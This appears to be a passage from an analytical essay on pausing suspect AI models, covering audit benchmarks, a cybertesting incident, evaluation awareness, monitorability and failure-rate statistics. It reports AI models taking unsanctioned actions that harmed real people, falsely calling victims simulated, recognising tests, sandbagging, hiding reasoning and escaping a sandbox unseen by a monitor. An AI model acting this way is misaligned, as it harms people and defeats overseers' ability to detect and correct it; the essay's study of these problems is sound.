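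The investigator tried each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Human teams couldn't have done this, because people who have learned the answer can't be tested on the same model again. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading a model's internals generally did worse than that, so the successful teams in the 2025 experiment may have owed much of their success to the training data.

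Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, the investigator identified the behavior in 51.3% of its attempts on models that had read documents describing it and then gone through fairly weak training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behavior and whose later training had directly penalized confessions.

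Even if investigations are cheap, repeating them only partly makes up for a 22.2% success rate. Ten independent attempts would have a 92% chance of finding the behavior at least once (1 − 0.778^10), but the real chance is lower because some behaviors are much harder to find than others. Ten attempts would also produce 100 guesses, most of them wrong, and a developer would have no list of correct answers to check them against.

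The more serious limitation is that all 56 models were misaligned, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model, or what would justify clearing one. False positives are a real possibility, because a tool meant to make the models more honest often made them report misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

### Faults that nobody planted

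Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training the model further on one subject, which changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults developed during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The person who plants a fault also knows how to describe it, while a natural fault may be a mixture of tendencies with no name, which two investigators might reasonably describe differently.

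The inquiry into Mythos 5 is the best available comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of AISI's 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. AISI and Anthropic therefore started with recordings of the misbehavior, a much better start than the teams in the 2025 experiment had. They published their findings on October 23, 87 days after the tests ended. Some of that time presumably went to writing and other work, but it is still much longer than three days.

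Even then, the explanation was incomplete. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

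Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's attacks on simulated people as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model described its victims as unreal. That seems right, since Mythos 5 used the same excuse when the victims were real.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or more aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In a hold, better training would be a reason to release a model, while greater awareness of the test would be a reason to keep it off.

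### What a repaired model would have to show

Engineers have studied metal fatigue for well over a century, so investigators who saw the cracks in the MD-11's lugs knew roughly how such damage grows. AI researchers, however, have no accepted account of how misalignment arises. The FAA let the 787 fly again without finding the root cause of its battery failures, but it could rely on the steel box around the battery to contain another one. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a monitoring system that stops dangerous actions, and AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

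There is no agreed standard for clearing an AI model either. The new MCAS must switch itself off when its two sensors disagree by a set amount, which anyone with the right equipment can check. OpenAI demanded "more evidence of alignment" before its largest training run but specified no such test.

Some AI researchers have borrowed from the older industries to fill this gap. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitoring as a core part of the company's "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and nuclear companies were writing them long before AI companies existed. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, take their title from aviation and call for better tools for measuring AI safety. The borrowing is sensible, but a safety case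 only organizes the evidence, so it is of little use to an inspector if the measurements in it are unreliable.

Retraining a model can also change its behavior on almost any task, so earlier test results become weaker evidence about the new version. When Boeing rewrote MCAS, the wings and engines stayed the same, and most of what the FAA knew about them still applied. A model, by contrast, has no separate component for honesty that a developer can replace.

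Retraining can also hide a fault without fixing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have hidden behaviors, and many of the models readily confessed when asked. After being trained not to confess, the models did so far less often, but all of them still showed the hidden behavior more strongly than the original model did. A developer that retrains a suspect model until it stops setting off alarms could hide a fault in the same way by accident.

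The OpenAI study adds that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. If so, fixing a model with more reinforcement learning may also make the next tests less informative.

### A product that can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has a partial precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars. Until 2015 the company sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the fraud after measuring exhaust on the road. But people wrote that software deliberately, and other engineers could read it once they knew what to look for, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to.

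The AI equivalent of a road test is to replay real work, as OpenAI did with 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. So the replays seem to have been distinguishable from real work fairly often, at least for Astra.

Awareness of being tested probably does not explain most of Astra's improvement on these tasks, for two reasons. First, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of recordings, one real and one from an Astra replay, and asked which was real. Sol picked the replay 42.6% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Second, when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

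This works only for awareness that a model writes down, and models are getting better at thinking without writing. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had published a reassuring study, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for AISI that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story, gives some of AISI's figures:

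- Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest that earlier models could manage would take such a student about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
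- Testers told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The model was following instructions, so the result shows its ability to escape rather than its tendency to do so.

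Still, investigators don't yet know a suspect model's aims, so they have to worry about what it can do. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is especially hard to detect. In late 2025 AISI published an experiment that compared ten ways of detecting it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that studying the models' answers alone was not enough. Transformer reported OpenAI's assessment that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The same story quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety work it doesn't like.

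That worry also weakens one of the main reasons to expect AI holds to be short. If AI does most of the investigating, investigators also need to check how good that AI is, and the most capable assistant available may well be the suspect model or a closely related one. Developers can use an older model instead, but it will probably be slower and miss more.

### What a million clean runs can show

On September 9, six days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI clarified that the absence of observed failures behind the model's perfect scores "does not establish reliability across settings". How much weight those scores deserve also depends on the failures that remained in other tests, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

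OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and Astra triggered it in none of the 54,218 replayed tasks. By the rule of three, the rate is below 3/54,218, or about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a million tasks a day would still include about 55 such actions.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the upper limit on the true rate becomes

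p ≈ 3/(n × d)

where n is the number of runs. If the monitor catches half, the limit doubles to one in 9,000. If it catches one in ten, the limit is one in 1,800. And if the model can hide such plans completely, d is zero and any number of clean runs is compatible with any rate of scheming.

More runs help less than one might hope, because runs of similar prompts tend to give similar results. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and runs each one 1,000 times without a failure. Statisticians measure how alike the runs within a group are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per prompt, a standard approximation is that n runs are worth only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the million runs this gives:

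| Correlation between runs of one prompt | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of repetition. The developer would learn much more from 100,000 different prompts with ten runs each. At a correlation of 0.1, those runs would be equivalent to about 526,000 independent runs instead of 9,900.

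The prompts also have to include the situations in which the model would misbehave. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A million conversations with ordinary users would never have triggered that fault. Early studies of natalizumab missed the higher risk in later years for a similar reason, but doctors could observe that risk by waiting. If a model would misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control of its own training, testers would have to stage that chance convincingly, and a capable model might recognize the test.

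### A deadline or a condition

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that "pacing the frontier" means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether they take that time by choice or because they have to, according to Axios. She rejects pausing for a set period. On this view, the hold should last until the model passes.

After its agents attacked real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to making three changes before resuming: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they ran, and rethinking how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it made the changes and resumed most testing about eight weeks after disclosing the incident. These conditions concerned networks and procedures, which engineers can inspect. Alignment is much harder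 to turn into a checklist, and a vague condition could keep a harmless model off indefinitely or let an impatient company clear its model too soon.

There is a decent case for fixed short windows. Outsiders can easily verify that a company waited 30 days, and customers can plan around the wait. A company may also be more willing to stop if it knows when the stop will end. The voluntary US framework for examining new models has these advantages because it sets a 30-day limit. Such a window makes sense for screening every new model, since most will presumably give reviewers no reason for alarm.

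An automatic 30-day limit makes much less sense for a model already under suspicion, because the passing of 30 days doesn't show that the model is safe. It also gives the developer less reason to look for problems. The FDA's 30-day clock seems better than either extreme, because it starts only when the company has answered every objection and doesn't end the hold automatically. An AI regulator could have the same deadline without promising that the model will return to service.

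The main objection to leaving a hold open is competition from rivals. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees with 1,386 signatories, describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in a sequel two months later, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

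Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. His group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the group would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

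A hold on an AI model could make everyone less safe if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. Aviation has no close equivalent to this risk. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Airbus may have gained customers, but its aircraft did not become more dangerous as a result.

That is a serious argument against one company halting all its research for years, but a much weaker one against holding a single suspect model, because the developer can usually keep working with an earlier one. A lead over rivals is also of little use if the model providing it is secretly working against its developer. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra so quickly that it can't have lost much of its position by dropping the model.

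Axios reported that Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Companies can't make verification much easier in the short run, but they could reduce the effect of market pressure by settling who decides, and on what evidence, before any model comes under suspicion.
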